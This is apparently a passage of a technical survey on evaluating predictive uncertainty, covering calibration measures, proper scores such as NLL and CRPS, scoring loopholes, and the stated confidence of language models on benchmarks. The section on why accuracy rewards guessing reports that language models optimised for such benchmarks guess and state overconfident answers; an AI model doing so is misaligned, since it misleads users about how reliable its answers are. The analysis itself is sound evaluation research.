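On the real data, most of the measures fell into two groups. The first contained the proper scores, including NLL, along with RMSE and sharpness. The second contained measures based on coverage, including the calibration error of Kuleshov and colleagues. ENCE was loosely related to this second group. The two groups ranked some of the datasets in opposite orders. On the synthetic data, ENCE was negatively correlated with most of the other measures.

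A good model can do well on some of these measures and poorly on others. RMSE doesn't use the predicted variance at all, and proper scores depend on how predictable the outcome is. On a dataset with noisy outcomes, a model can therefore have excellent calibration and poor scores. Wibbeke and colleagues regard these disagreements as inconsistencies because they expect a good model to do well on every measure, but that expectation is too strong.

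Their results for recalibration are more worrying. They applied four recalibration methods to each real dataset and ignored changes of 3% or less. In nearly every case, at least one measure improved while another got worse, so a developer could make almost any recalibration look successful by choosing which measure to report.

Wibbeke and colleagues tested which measures to trust by simulating predictions with known standard deviations and then distorting them in four ways. A measure passed if it got worse by at least 3%. ENCE, UCE and the coverage width-based criterion (CWC) were the most reliable when both the means and the standard deviations were distorted. CWC is the average width of the 95% intervals, multiplied by a steep penalty if they cover too few outcomes. It was the most stable of the three, but someone has to choose the penalty's strength, and it checks only one coverage level.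 The researchers therefore recommend ENCE, with at least 500 to 1,000 cases.

CWC also has a loophole. The penalty multiplies the width, so intervals of zero width get a CWC of zero, the best possible value.

The 3% threshold makes the proper scores look less sensitive than they are. One of the distortions multiplied every standard deviation by 0.9. For normal errors, this raises the expected NLL by 0.012, which is less than 1% of the original 1.42 if the correct standard deviation is 1. The same distortion raises ENCE from zero to 11%, apart from noise. The threshold therefore favours measures that are close to zero for a calibrated network. Percentage changes in NLL are not meaningful anyway, because changing the outcome's units adds a constant to the NLL.

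Another distortion multiplied every predicted mean by 0.9. Proper scores other than NLL often improved, which Wibbeke and colleagues count as a failure. But in their simulation, each prediction is the true value plus random noise. Multiplying such a prediction by 0.9 reduces its expected squared error whenever the true value is within about 4.4 noise standard deviations of zero, so some of the predictions probably got better.

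The experiments are good evidence that ENCE detects differences between predicted and actual error, but they do not show that the model with the lowest ENCE is best. None of the distortions replaced varying variances with a constant one.

### Molecules unlike the training data

Busk and colleagues' study shows how misleading ENCE can be for comparing results. For each test in the table, they trained a new ensemble of five networks to predict the energy of small organic molecules from two collections, QM9 and the more diverse PC9. For tests within one collection, they split its molecules at random. For tests across collections, they trained on molecules found only in one and tested on molecules found only in the other. Before each test, they recalibrated the variances on held-out molecules. The coefficient of variation is again that of the predicted standard deviations.

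| Training data | Test data | RMSE (eV) | ENCE | NLL | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | QM9 | 0.034 | 7.2% | −3.08 | 1.73 |
| PC9 | PC9 | 0.084 | 6.5% | −2.60 | 2.20 |
| PC9 | QM9 | 0.174 | 3.1% | −0.54 | 0.56 |
| QM9 | PC9 | 0.741 | 2.2% | 0.81 | 0.63 |

The order by ENCE is the reverse of the order by NLL and RMSE. The ensemble in the last row has the lowest ENCE, although its errors are more than 20 times as large as those in the first row. Its predicted standard deviations also vary much less relative to their mean, which makes them less useful for identifying unreliable predictions.

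Part of the difference in ENCE is sampling noise. The first two test sets contain 13,885 and 9,234 molecules, while the last two contain 112,108 and 77,615. With 15 bins and normally distributed errors, even calibrated networks would have an ENCE of about 2% on the smaller sets and less than 1% on the larger ones.

The last ensemble also had the worst quantile calibration, because its errors were far from normal. Its variances were about right on average at each level, but intervals calculated from them by assuming normal errors would have the wrong coverage.

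### Blood pressure in known and new patients

Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, trained networks to estimate blood pressure from ten-second photoplethysmography recordings of surgical patients. Photoplethysmography measures the pulse by shining light into the skin, as many smartwatches do. The test recordings came from patients who were also in the training data in one version of the task, and only from new patients in the other.

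The best method depended on the measure. For systolic pressure in known patients, a large network with dropout had the smallest mean absolute error, 8.4 mmHg, and an ENCE of 6.2%. A network of the same design that predicted quantiles had an ENCE of 2.7% after recalibration, but a mean absolute error of 9.4 mmHg. The ENCE comparison favours the second network because Bench and colleagues did not recalibrate the first.

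Recalibration helped only with known patients. The table shows the effect of rescaling the predicted variances for systolic pressure. The intervals should cover 68% of outcomes.

| Method and patients | ENCE before | ENCE after | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, known | 10.3% | 8.2% | 76% | 70% |
| Quantile network, known | 13.9% | 2.7% | 65% | 71% |
| Ensemble, new | 4.1% | 10.7% | 68% | 63% |
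| Quantile network, new | 9.9% | 11.2% | 65% | 64% |

For new patients, the ensemble's intervals had almost exactly the right coverage before recalibration and were too narrow afterwards. Bench and colleagues suspect that the patients used for recalibration differed too much from the test patients, but they do not rule out a problem with their implementation.

The first explanation is plausible because the recalibration set for this task had 16,200 recordings from only 45 people, and the test set had 57,600 from 144. Errors tend to be similar across recordings from the same person, so these recordings provide much less information than the same number of independent ones. If the model's errors happened to be smaller for those 45 people than for most, recalibration would make the intervals too narrow for everyone else. Repeating the split with different patients would show how much the results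 depend on which patients are in each set.

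## A prediction contest scored by log density: loopholes, and the continuous ranked probability score

Coverage, PIT histograms and ENCE each test one property of a regression model's forecasts. Ranking models requires a proper score for the whole predictive distribution. The obvious choice is NLL, computed from the predicted density at the outcome instead of a probability. The Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge, which had two classification tasks and three regression tasks, used NLL for the regression tasks. Twenty groups had entered by the deadline in December 2004. According to *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge* (Quiñonero-Candela, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2006), the contest was meant to test how well learning algorithms make probabilistic predictions instead of the usual point predictions.

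NLL severely penalizes variances that are too small, as they often are because a model's errors are smaller on its training data than on new data. Cawley, Talbot and Chapelle (2006) removed this bias by predicting each training case with a model fitted to all the others, and tested the method on all three regression tasks. NLL also has a loophole unrelated to the quality of the variances.

### How a narrow spike beats an honest forecast

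Suppose a thermometer records temperatures to the nearest tenth of a degree. An honest forecaster states a normal distribution with a mean of 20 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. If the thermometer shows 21.0, the density there is 0.176 and the NLL is 1.74.

A second forecaster takes the same distribution and squeezes the probability around each tenth of a degree into a spike of width s on that exact value. Each spike is 0.1/s times as high as the original density, so the NLL falls by ln(0.1/s) every day. For s = 0.000001 the reduction is 11.5, and the NLL at 21.0 is −9.78, which is negative because the density there is greater than 1. Narrower spikes reduce the NLL without limit, although the second forecaster knows no more about the weather than the first.

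A single repeated value among the outcomes is enough for a forecaster to exploit the log score. Suppose 1% of the outcomes are exactly zero, and a forecaster who always states N(0, 2) moves 1% of the probability into a spike of width s at zero. The NLL falls by about −ln s, less a constant, on days with a zero and rises by 0.01 on the other days. With s = 10⁻²⁰, the average NLL improves by 0.42, which is more than the ideal forecaster's advantage of 0.34 over the climatological one in the simulation with four forecasters.

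This can happen even though NLL is strictly proper, because Gneiting and Raftery define propriety relative to a class of distributions, and the guarantee for NLL covers only outcomes whose true distribution has a density. The distribution of rounded temperatures has no density, since single values have positive probability. There is then no best density to report, because a narrower spike always scores better. *AdaCat* (2022) explains that the data lie on a set of measure zero, so a model can make its density there arbitrarily high.

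The continuous version of the Brier score, which is the integral of the squared density minus twice the density at the outcome, has the same loophole. With 1% of outcomes at zero, a spike of width s holding 1% of the probability lowers this score by about 0.0001/s, which grows much faster than −ln s as s shrinks.

One remedy is to score the probability of the interval that the recorded value stands for. Both forecasters give the range from 20.95 to 21.05 a probability of 0.0176, so both get an NLL of 4.04. Another remedy is to add random noise to the outcomes, which is standard for models of digital images, where brightness is a whole number from 0 to 255. Uniform noise of the right size spreads each recorded value over its whole interval, so a narrow spike nearly always misses. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) explains that the score is then closely related to the NLL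 of a discrete model. *Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) notes that diffusion models learn from data with normally distributed noise, and that testing them with uniform noise worsens their measured likelihood.

### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) closes the loophole by using cumulative probabilities instead of densities. If F(x) is the forecast probability of a value at or below x, and y is the outcome, then

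CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the squared difference is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", so CRPS adds up the Brier scores for all possible thresholds.

The proof for the Brier score therefore carries over. If G is the true cumulative distribution, the expected CRPS is

∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx + ∫ G(x)(1 − G(x)) dx.

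The forecaster controls only the first integral, which is zero when F = G. CRPS is strictly proper for all distributions with a finite mean, including those with repeated values. In the thermometer example, switching from the smooth forecast to spikes improves the expected CRPS by about 0.0001 degrees, out of 1.13.

An equivalent formula is

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average distance from the forecast to the outcome. Alone, it would reward a forecaster for putting all the probability on the median. The second term gives credit for stated uncertainty. For example, suppose a forecast gives equal probabilities to 18, 20 and 22 degrees, and the outcome is 21. The average distance to the outcome is 5/3. The average distance between two draws is 16/9, so CRPS is 5/3 − 8/9 = 0.78 degrees.

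*Easy Uncertainty Quantification (EasyUQ)* (2022) attributes the popularity of CRPS to three properties: it accepts any type of distribution, it has the same unit as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error if the forecast is a single value. For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, there is a closed form:

CRPS = σ[z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π], with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of N(0, 1).

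### One surprise under both scores

These are the scores of the forecast N(0, 1) for different outcomes:

| Outcome | NLL | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.92 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 13.42 | 4.44 |
| 10 | 50.92 | 9.44 |

For large errors, NLL grows with the square of the error, while CRPS grows only in proportion to it. A more cautious forecaster who states N(0, 9) gets an NLL of 3.41 and a CRPS of 3.43 when the outcome is 5. On ordinary days, when the outcome follows N(0, 1), this forecaster scores worse than one who states N(0, 1), by an average of 0.65 in NLL and 0.27 in CRPS. The benefit of caution on one day with an outcome of 5 offsets the average loss over 15 ordinary days under NLL, but over fewer than four under CRPS.

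A few cases can dominate an average NLL. Lindgren simulated data whose mean and variance both depended on an input. A model with a constant mean and variance had an average squared error of 8.3 on the test data, against 7.0 for a model that let both vary. The difference in NLL was much larger, 4.1 against 1.7, and a few observations caused most of the simpler model's penalty. Lindgren recommends comparing two models' scores case by case to see whether one is better in general or only on a few outliers.

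CRPS has the opposite weakness. Suppose there is a 1% chance each day that the outcome comes from N(5, 1) instead of N(0, 1), and a forecaster ignores this chance. The omission raises the expected CRPS by only 0.0004, as much as shifting the mean of an otherwise correct N(0, 1) forecast by 0.04 standard deviations. It raises the expected NLL by as much as a shift of 0.38 standard deviations. A ranking based on CRPS would therefore poorly serve a user who mainly fears the rare event, such as a flood planner.

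The scores also lead to different models if the assumed distribution has the wrong shape. *Estimation of Accurate and Calibrated Uncertainties in Deterministic models* (2020) derives ε²/ln 2 as the variance that minimises CRPS for a single error ε. NLL is lowest at ε², so minimising CRPS gives a standard deviation 20% larger. Over many errors with heavy tails, however, minimising CRPS gives a smaller standard deviation than minimising NLL. Suppose 90% of a model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the rest have one of 5. The best single normal distribution has a standard deviation of 1.84 under NLL and 1.17 under CRPS. Its 90% intervals cover 94% of outcomes under NLL and 88% under CRPS. The CRPS fit is narrower because it mostly suits the small errors, whereas fitting by NLL widens every forecast to allow for the large ones.

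### Near misses

NLL is a local score, meaning it depends only on the density at the outcome. CRPS also depends on how much probability the forecast placed nearby. If a forecaster expects 20 degrees and it is 21, many users would want the score to give some credit for the near miss.

With two-peaked forecasts, however, a score that depends on distance can be misleading. Suppose a forecast is an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. An outcome of 3 is at one of the peaks, while an outcome of 0 is practically impossible under the forecast. NLL is 0.92 at 3 and 18.2 at 0. CRPS is 1.56 at 3 and 1.36 at 0, so it gives the practically impossible outcome the better score, because 0 is the forecast's median.

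This doesn't contradict propriety, which compares different forecasts for the same true distribution, not different outcomes for the same forecast. If outcomes near zero were common, a forecaster who predicted them would get a better average CRPS. The example is a good reason not to judge a single forecast by its CRPS, but a weaker reason not to use the average.

### Averaging over easy and hard cases

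CRPS is in the units of the outcome, so cases with large uncertainty have more influence on the average. Bolin and Wallin (2019) show that this can produce unintuitive rankings. Suppose nine weather stations have a true standard deviation of 1 degree and a tenth has one of 10 degrees. One forecaster states half the correct standard deviation at only the nine stations, and another does so at only the tenth. The second forecaster has the worse average CRPS, because the same relative error raises CRPS ten times as much at the tenth station. Under NLL, the first forecaster's excess over a correct forecast is nine times the second's.

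Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled CRPS, which divides E|X − y| by E|X − X′| and adds half the logarithm of E|X − X′|. This score is also proper, and it treats the same relative error equally at all ten stations. The ordinary CRPS is the better choice if an error of one degree matters equally at every station, as it might for a company that pays for heating at all ten.

Meteorologists often convert an average score into a skill score, which is 0 for a reference forecast such as climatology and 1 for a perfect forecast. This removes the units, but Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even if the original score is proper. Murphy showed that for skill scores based on the Brier score, the gain from dishonest reports becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

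### Scoring an interval

Gneiting and Raftery introduced the interval score for models that produce only a prediction interval. For a central interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome misses the interval.

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and the penalty is 20 per degree. The forecast of 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 gives an interval from 16.7 to 23.3. The score is 6.6 if the outcome is 22 and about 41 if it is 25.

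The penalty is exactly large enough to make the score proper. Raising the upper end by a small amount adds that amount to the score every day, and subtracts 20 times as much on days when the outcome is above it. The two balance when the outcome is above the upper end on one day in 20, so the best upper end is the 95% quantile. By the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 5% quantile. The score also closes the loophole in the previous section's coverage width-based criterion, where zero-width intervals get a perfect result. If the forecast is correct, the 90% interval scores 8.3 on average, and a zero-width interval at 20 degrees scores 31.9.

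### Weather ensembles with few members

Weather services use CRPS to evaluate ensemble forecasts, and developers of AI weather models now also train on it. The formula with distances is convenient for both uses because it works directly on the ensemble members, without a density. If the ensemble is small, however, the score needs a correction.

The usual calculation averages |X − X′| over all M² pairs of the M members, including each member paired with itself. Those M distances are zero, so the average understates the spread. If the members are independent draws from the correct distribution N(0, 1), the expected CRPS is 0.564(1 + 1/M) instead of 0.564. Training on this score also teaches a network to make its forecasts too narrow:

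| Members | Expected CRPS with the correct spread | Spread with the best expected CRPS, as a share of the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 | 38% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 83% |
| 50 | 0.58 | 96% |

The fair CRPS divides the sum of the distances by M(M − 1) instead of M², which removes the bias. For the ensemble of 18, 20 and 22 degrees, this lowers the score from 0.78 to 0.33.

The fair version can fail to penalise a stray member. If all members but one equal the outcome and the last is d degrees away, both terms are d/M and the score is zero, however large d is, so training does not correct the stray member. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has run an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, since July 2025. Its developers trained it on a mixture of the fair and the ordinary CRPS, which keeps most of the fair version's correction and still penalises stray members.

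Forecasters usually check the spread separately. In a reliable ensemble, the outcome behaves like one more member, so the mean squared error of the ensemble mean should be (1 + 1/M) times the average ensemble variance. With ten members and a spread of 2 degrees, the root mean squared error should be 2.10 degrees. This check uses overall averages, like the comparison of mean variance and mean squared error in the previous section, so grouping the days by spread is a stronger test.

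CRPS at single locations also doesn't measure how the locations are related. Suppose the temperatures in ten towns always rise and fall together, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. Shuffling the ensemble members separately in each town leaves every town's CRPS unchanged, but reduces the standard deviation of the regional average to about 0.6 degrees. Calculating CRPS for the regional average would reveal this. The energy score, which Gneiting and Raftery introduced, replaces the distances between numbers with distances between vectors of temperatures. Google DeepMind's FGN, a weather model from 2025, is trained on the CRPS at single locations, but each member uses one random input for the whole globe, which encourages consistent maps.

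### How far proper scores agree

Tabular foundation models are networks that have been pretrained on many tables and can predict a new table's missing values without further training. Many output a full predictive distribution, but the usual benchmarks score only point predictions. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) therefore compares such models with older methods on 101 regression datasets, using CRPS, interval scores and several other proper scores.

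The benchmark converts every forecast to a histogram. For scores based on densities, it also smooths the forecasts of models that don't produce histograms, which limits how much they can gain from narrow spikes. It leaves out datasets with few distinct target values, because those are really classification tasks. This doesn't exclude datasets that have many distinct values but in which one value is very common, such as daily rainfall, which is often zero.

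In the September 2026 results, ExaOneTabular and TabPFNv3 led on CRPS with average ranks of 8.72 and 8.73. An older TabPFN model, fine-tuned on a score that replaces the squared differences in CRPS with logarithms, came third with 11.08. Without fine-tuning, its average rank was 18.21. The leading group was significantly better than baselines such as a version of XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. But the differences in score among these four models were negligible by the benchmark's measure of effect size, so their exact order matters little.

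The ranking changed with the score, and models that did well on point predictions could rank lower on probabilistic scores. A companion paper, *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026), reports that scores based on densities agree more with each other than with the family that includes CRPS. Landsgesell and colleagues cite a much stronger disagreement in a 2013 classification study by Merkle and Steyvers, where the rank correlation between the Brier score and NLL was only 0.15.

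An example in the companion paper shows one cause. Two models predict single values for a sine curve between −3 and 3. One is always 0.1 too high, and the other is perfect except between −0.2 and 0.2, where it is 2 too high. For single-value predictions, the energy score averages the error raised to the power β, and β = 1 gives CRPS. At β = 1, the first model scores 0.10 and the second 0.13. At β = 2, which gives the squared error, they score 0.01 and 0.27. At β = 0.2 the order reverses, with scores of 0.63 and 0.08. Which order is right depends on the application.

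Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned a TabPFN model on energy scores with different values of β and found that training on the score used for evaluation was not reliably the best choice. The version trained with β = 0.5 was among the best at every value of β they tested, while versions trained with larger values did not consistently do best on the score they were trained on. The researchers did not isolate the cause, which could be the training settings or the limited data. A developer can therefore train models on several scores and choose among them using the score that fits the application, calculated on held-out data.

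## Language models that state their confidence

An image classifier outputs probabilities, and a regression network can output a variance. A chatbot outputs text, so people who want to estimate its uncertainty must derive a number from how it generates its answer or ask it for one. Papers use "confidence" for at least three such numbers, each the probability of a different event.

### A token, a vote and a percentage

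A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" can serve as the confidence in answer B. This is the probability that the model writes "B", and a calibration test checks whether it matches how often B is right. With free text, the probability applies to one exact wording, so the probability of a single answer is split between wordings such as "Paris" and "It is Paris". *CalibraRL* (2026) averages the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. This average is easy to compute, but it isn't the probability of any event. If a model writes "30" with a probability of 0.1 and then "September" with 0.9, the average is 0.5, although the model gives that date a probability of only 0.09.

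Another approach is to ask the same question many times and calculate each answer's share of the total. This share estimates the probability that another attempt would give that answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and got three different wrong dates, so the disagreement was a useful warning. But when they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", all ten answers were 2 or 3, so one of these wrong answers had a share of at least 50%.

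Users can also ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines this number as the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct, which is what users care about. However, the stated number can be much less reliable than the information inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about correctness in the models' internal activity, but in a direction almost perpendicular to the direction for stated confidence.

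The percentage also depends on how the request is worded. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared several requests, such as asking for a number between 0.0 and 1.0 or between 0 and 10. Larger models gave more consistent values.

### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 contains two calibration plots of token probabilities on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, the probabilities closely matched the share of correct answers. After post-training, which uses reinforcement learning to turn the model into an assistant, they matched much less closely. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), this finding helped establish calibration as the standard measure of language models' confidence.

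Kalai and colleagues explain why pretraining tends to produce calibration. Take all the responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose that they make up a share a of the training text, but the model generates them with a total probability of b. If we multiply their probabilities by s and rescale everything to sum to 1, the NLL changes by

ln(1 + (s − 1)b) − a ln s.

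The slope of this expression at s = 1 is b − a. Unless a and b are equal, a small change in s lowers the NLL, and a model flexible enough to make that change should already have learned it. The argument covers only one threshold, so it proves less than a low calibration error would.

It also applies only to the training data. Image classifiers are calibrated on their training images too, but they become overconfident on new images because they memorise the training ones. Pretraining is probably less prone to this because there is too much text to memorise completely. Post-training optimises for goals other than a low NLL, so nothing in it keeps the probabilities calibrated.

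### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known figures on stated confidence come from *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE) by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, three quarters of which need a short free-text answer. Models are told to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the answer with a reference answer and records the confidence as 100% if the response doesn't state one.

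The calibration error is the root-mean-square version that Roelofs and colleagues also used for their simulated classifiers:

RMS calibration error = √(Σ (nₖ/N)(acc(k) − conf(k))²),

where bin k holds nₖ of the N answers. With the same bins, it is never lower than the usual ECE.

All eight models that Phan and colleagues tested in early 2025 had calibration errors above 70%. GPT-4o answered 2.7% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 89%. The most accurate model, o3-mini, answered 13.4% of the questions without images correctly and had a calibration error of 80% on them.

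Part of this overconfidence comes from how the organisers chose the questions. They accepted a free-text question only if GPT-4o and several other models had failed it. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. The filter removes those 900. If the model repeats its mistakes on the questions that remain, its accuracy is zero but its confidence is still 90%. Calibration always depends on the set of questions, as *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* stresses, and HLE is an extreme set for the models used in the filtering.

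The reference answers also affect the result. What the measure actually tests is whether the judge accepts an answer as matching the reference, and Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the references. A model that was always right and always certain would then have a measured error of about 15%. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected flawed questions and answers and tested newer models on both versions:

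| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 36% | 63% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56% | 46% | 70% | 28% |
| Grok-4.1 | 73% | 63% | 83% | 47% |

These figures date from February 2026. The corrections lowered every model's error by about ten points but didn't change the models' order, and all three were still far from calibrated. Results on HLE's successors won't be directly comparable with these figures. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, replaced HLE in its overall index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions.

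### Very low and very high accuracy

When almost every answer is wrong, the calibration error is close to the model's typical confidence. A model that was right 2.7% of the time and always stated 90% confidence would have an error of 87%, close to GPT-4o's. With the same stated confidence, the error would be 40% at 50% accuracy and zero at 90% accuracy. Calibration error can therefore fall from one generation of models to the next because accuracy rises, even if the models are no better at recognising their mistakes.

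A model can also get a low error on very hard questions by always stating 3% confidence, which is as uninformative as forecaster A's constant 0.5.

At very high accuracy, nearly any confident model looks calibrated. If a model is right 98% of the time and always claims certainty, its calibration error is only 2 percentage points. Users mainly want to know whether a model is less confident on the questions it gets wrong. At 98% accuracy, a test of 2,500 questions yields only 50 wrong answers, so it is better to examine those separately than to rely on an average over all the questions.

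### Confidence in round numbers

Language models often use only a few values when they state their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not their answers are correct.

Tied confidence values are a problem for some versions of the RMS calibration error. The code in *AssertBench* (2025) sorts the answers by confidence and splits them into bins of 50. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which tests proofs in theoretical computer science, follows HLE's released code with a setting of 40 for its 398 problems. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* instead describes HLE's measure as using 20 bins of equal width.

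Suppose that a model states 90% confidence on all 2,500 questions and is right 90% of the time. With a single bin, chance alone produces a typical calibration error of 0.6%. Splitting the tied answers into 25 bins of 100 raises this to 3%. The error is larger still if sorting leaves ties in their original order and the file lists the easy questions first. If the model is always right on the first half and right 80% of the time on the second, the measured error is about 10%, although the model's overall accuracy matches its stated confidence.

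Equal-width bins keep answers with the same stated confidence together, but if there are 20 bins, the top one mixes answers stated at 95%, 99% and 100%, and their calibration errors can cancel. The simplest solution is to use one bin per stated value. When there are few distinct values and many answers at each, the accuracy at a value directly estimates the calibration curve there. This avoids the assumptions about the curve's shape that we needed for image classifiers, whose confidences are almost all different.

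Clustering also limits discrimination. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on 920 answers, of which 60% are right, and 70% confidence on 80 answers, of which 40% are right. Answers with the lower confidence are more often wrong, but the area under the ROC curve is only 0.53, barely above the 0.5 that a constant confidence would give.

### Scoring stated confidence without bins

The Brier score needs no bins, and it can be applied to stated confidence by treating a correct answer as the event. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used the Brier score to compare 15 models and one human tester. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate model, with 82.7% of answers correct, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of the models, 0.103. Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence every time.

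The human tester answered 70.5% of the questions correctly and had a Brier score of 0.105. Stating 70.5% confidence on every question would have given 0.208, so the tester must have been good at telling right answers from wrong ones. *ConfidenceBench* treats the score as a measure of calibration, but this result reflects discrimination at least as much.

The models were also underconfident on questions designed to be unknowable. They stated 25% confidence, as for a guess, but were right far more often than that.

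### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Many tests don't require models to state their confidence. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model whose answer has a probability p of being right then gets p points on average by answering and zero by abstaining, so always answering maximises its expected score. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including HLE, gave no credit for abstaining. They argue that hallucinations (plausible but false statements) persist partly because developers optimise models for such tests. These tests do reward guessing, but that doesn't establish how many hallucinations the incentive causes.

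They propose adding a confidence threshold t to the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, and no answer earns 0. The expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. A model that is 60% sure of its answer can therefore expect these scores:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of answering | Better choice |
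|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | Answer |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.20 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 0.90 | 9 | −3.00 | Abstain |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but that corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

Announcing the threshold is important because otherwise a cautious model and a bold one may each be right for different users, and the test rewards whichever suits its hidden penalty. If the instructions state the threshold t, the best policy for every t is to answer when the probability of being right exceeds t. The test can then check whether the model adapts to t without asking for a percentage.

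The rule is closely related to the Brier score. When its scores are multiplied by 1 − t, the loss relative to perfect foresight is t for a wrong answer and 1 − t for abstaining when the answer would have been right. The cost-loss users in the section on solar flares have the same losses. For a fixed set of answers, averaging these losses over all thresholds gives half the Brier score of the model's confidence.

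Models can have their own confidence thresholds for answering. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B could abstain but had no instructions on when to do so. In 1,000 trials, it tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and abstaining scores 0. An answer with a 39% chance of being right then loses 0.22 points on average, so this model would answer too often.

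### What a hallucination rate measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed penalty to wrong answers on 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but don't state the penalty. A second language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, which is the rule above with t = 0.5. A model that never answered would have scored 0 and ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

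The benchmark's hallucination rate is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know, not how many of its answers are wrong.

Version 1.1, from October 2026, uses revised questions, so its results can't be compared with those from 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol at their highest effort settings.

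A model that knows a lot can still have a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so about 22% of its responses were wrong. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among the 32% of responses that were not correct. Among its right and wrong answers combined, only about 24% were wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so its accuracy was about 59%, and about 7% of its right and wrong answers combined were wrong. Carbon is clearly more reliable when it answers, but the difference is smaller than the one between the two hallucination rates.

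The rate can rise when a model learns more. If a model answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly, answers 50 incorrectly and abstains on 450, its rate is 50/500, or 10%. If it then learns the answers to 400 of the questions on which it abstained, it still makes 50 mistakes, but its rate is now 50/100, or 50%.

Nor is the hallucination rate a calibration error, because it ignores how confident the answers are. Here are two made-up models with 1,000 questions each:

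| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, no answer | 600, 400, 0 | 300, 100, 600 |
| Stated confidence | 90% on 600 answers (540 right), 15% on 400 (60 right) | 99% on all 400 answers |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 14% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 24% |
| Net score | 20 | 20 |

Model X never abstains, but its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Model Y usually abstains when it lacks the answer, but is badly overconfident when it does answer. If X withheld every answer to which it assigns 15% confidence, its hallucination rate would fall to 13% and its net score would rise to 48, while its calibration error would stay at zero.

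Artificial Analysis includes this test in its overall index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. If the second part is scored as 100% minus the hallucination rate, a model with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate gains from an extra answer only if that answer is at least 77% likely to be right. With 30% accuracy and the same hallucination rate, the threshold is 53%. The index therefore doesn't reward blind guessing on these questions, but the threshold for answering rises with the model's accuracy.

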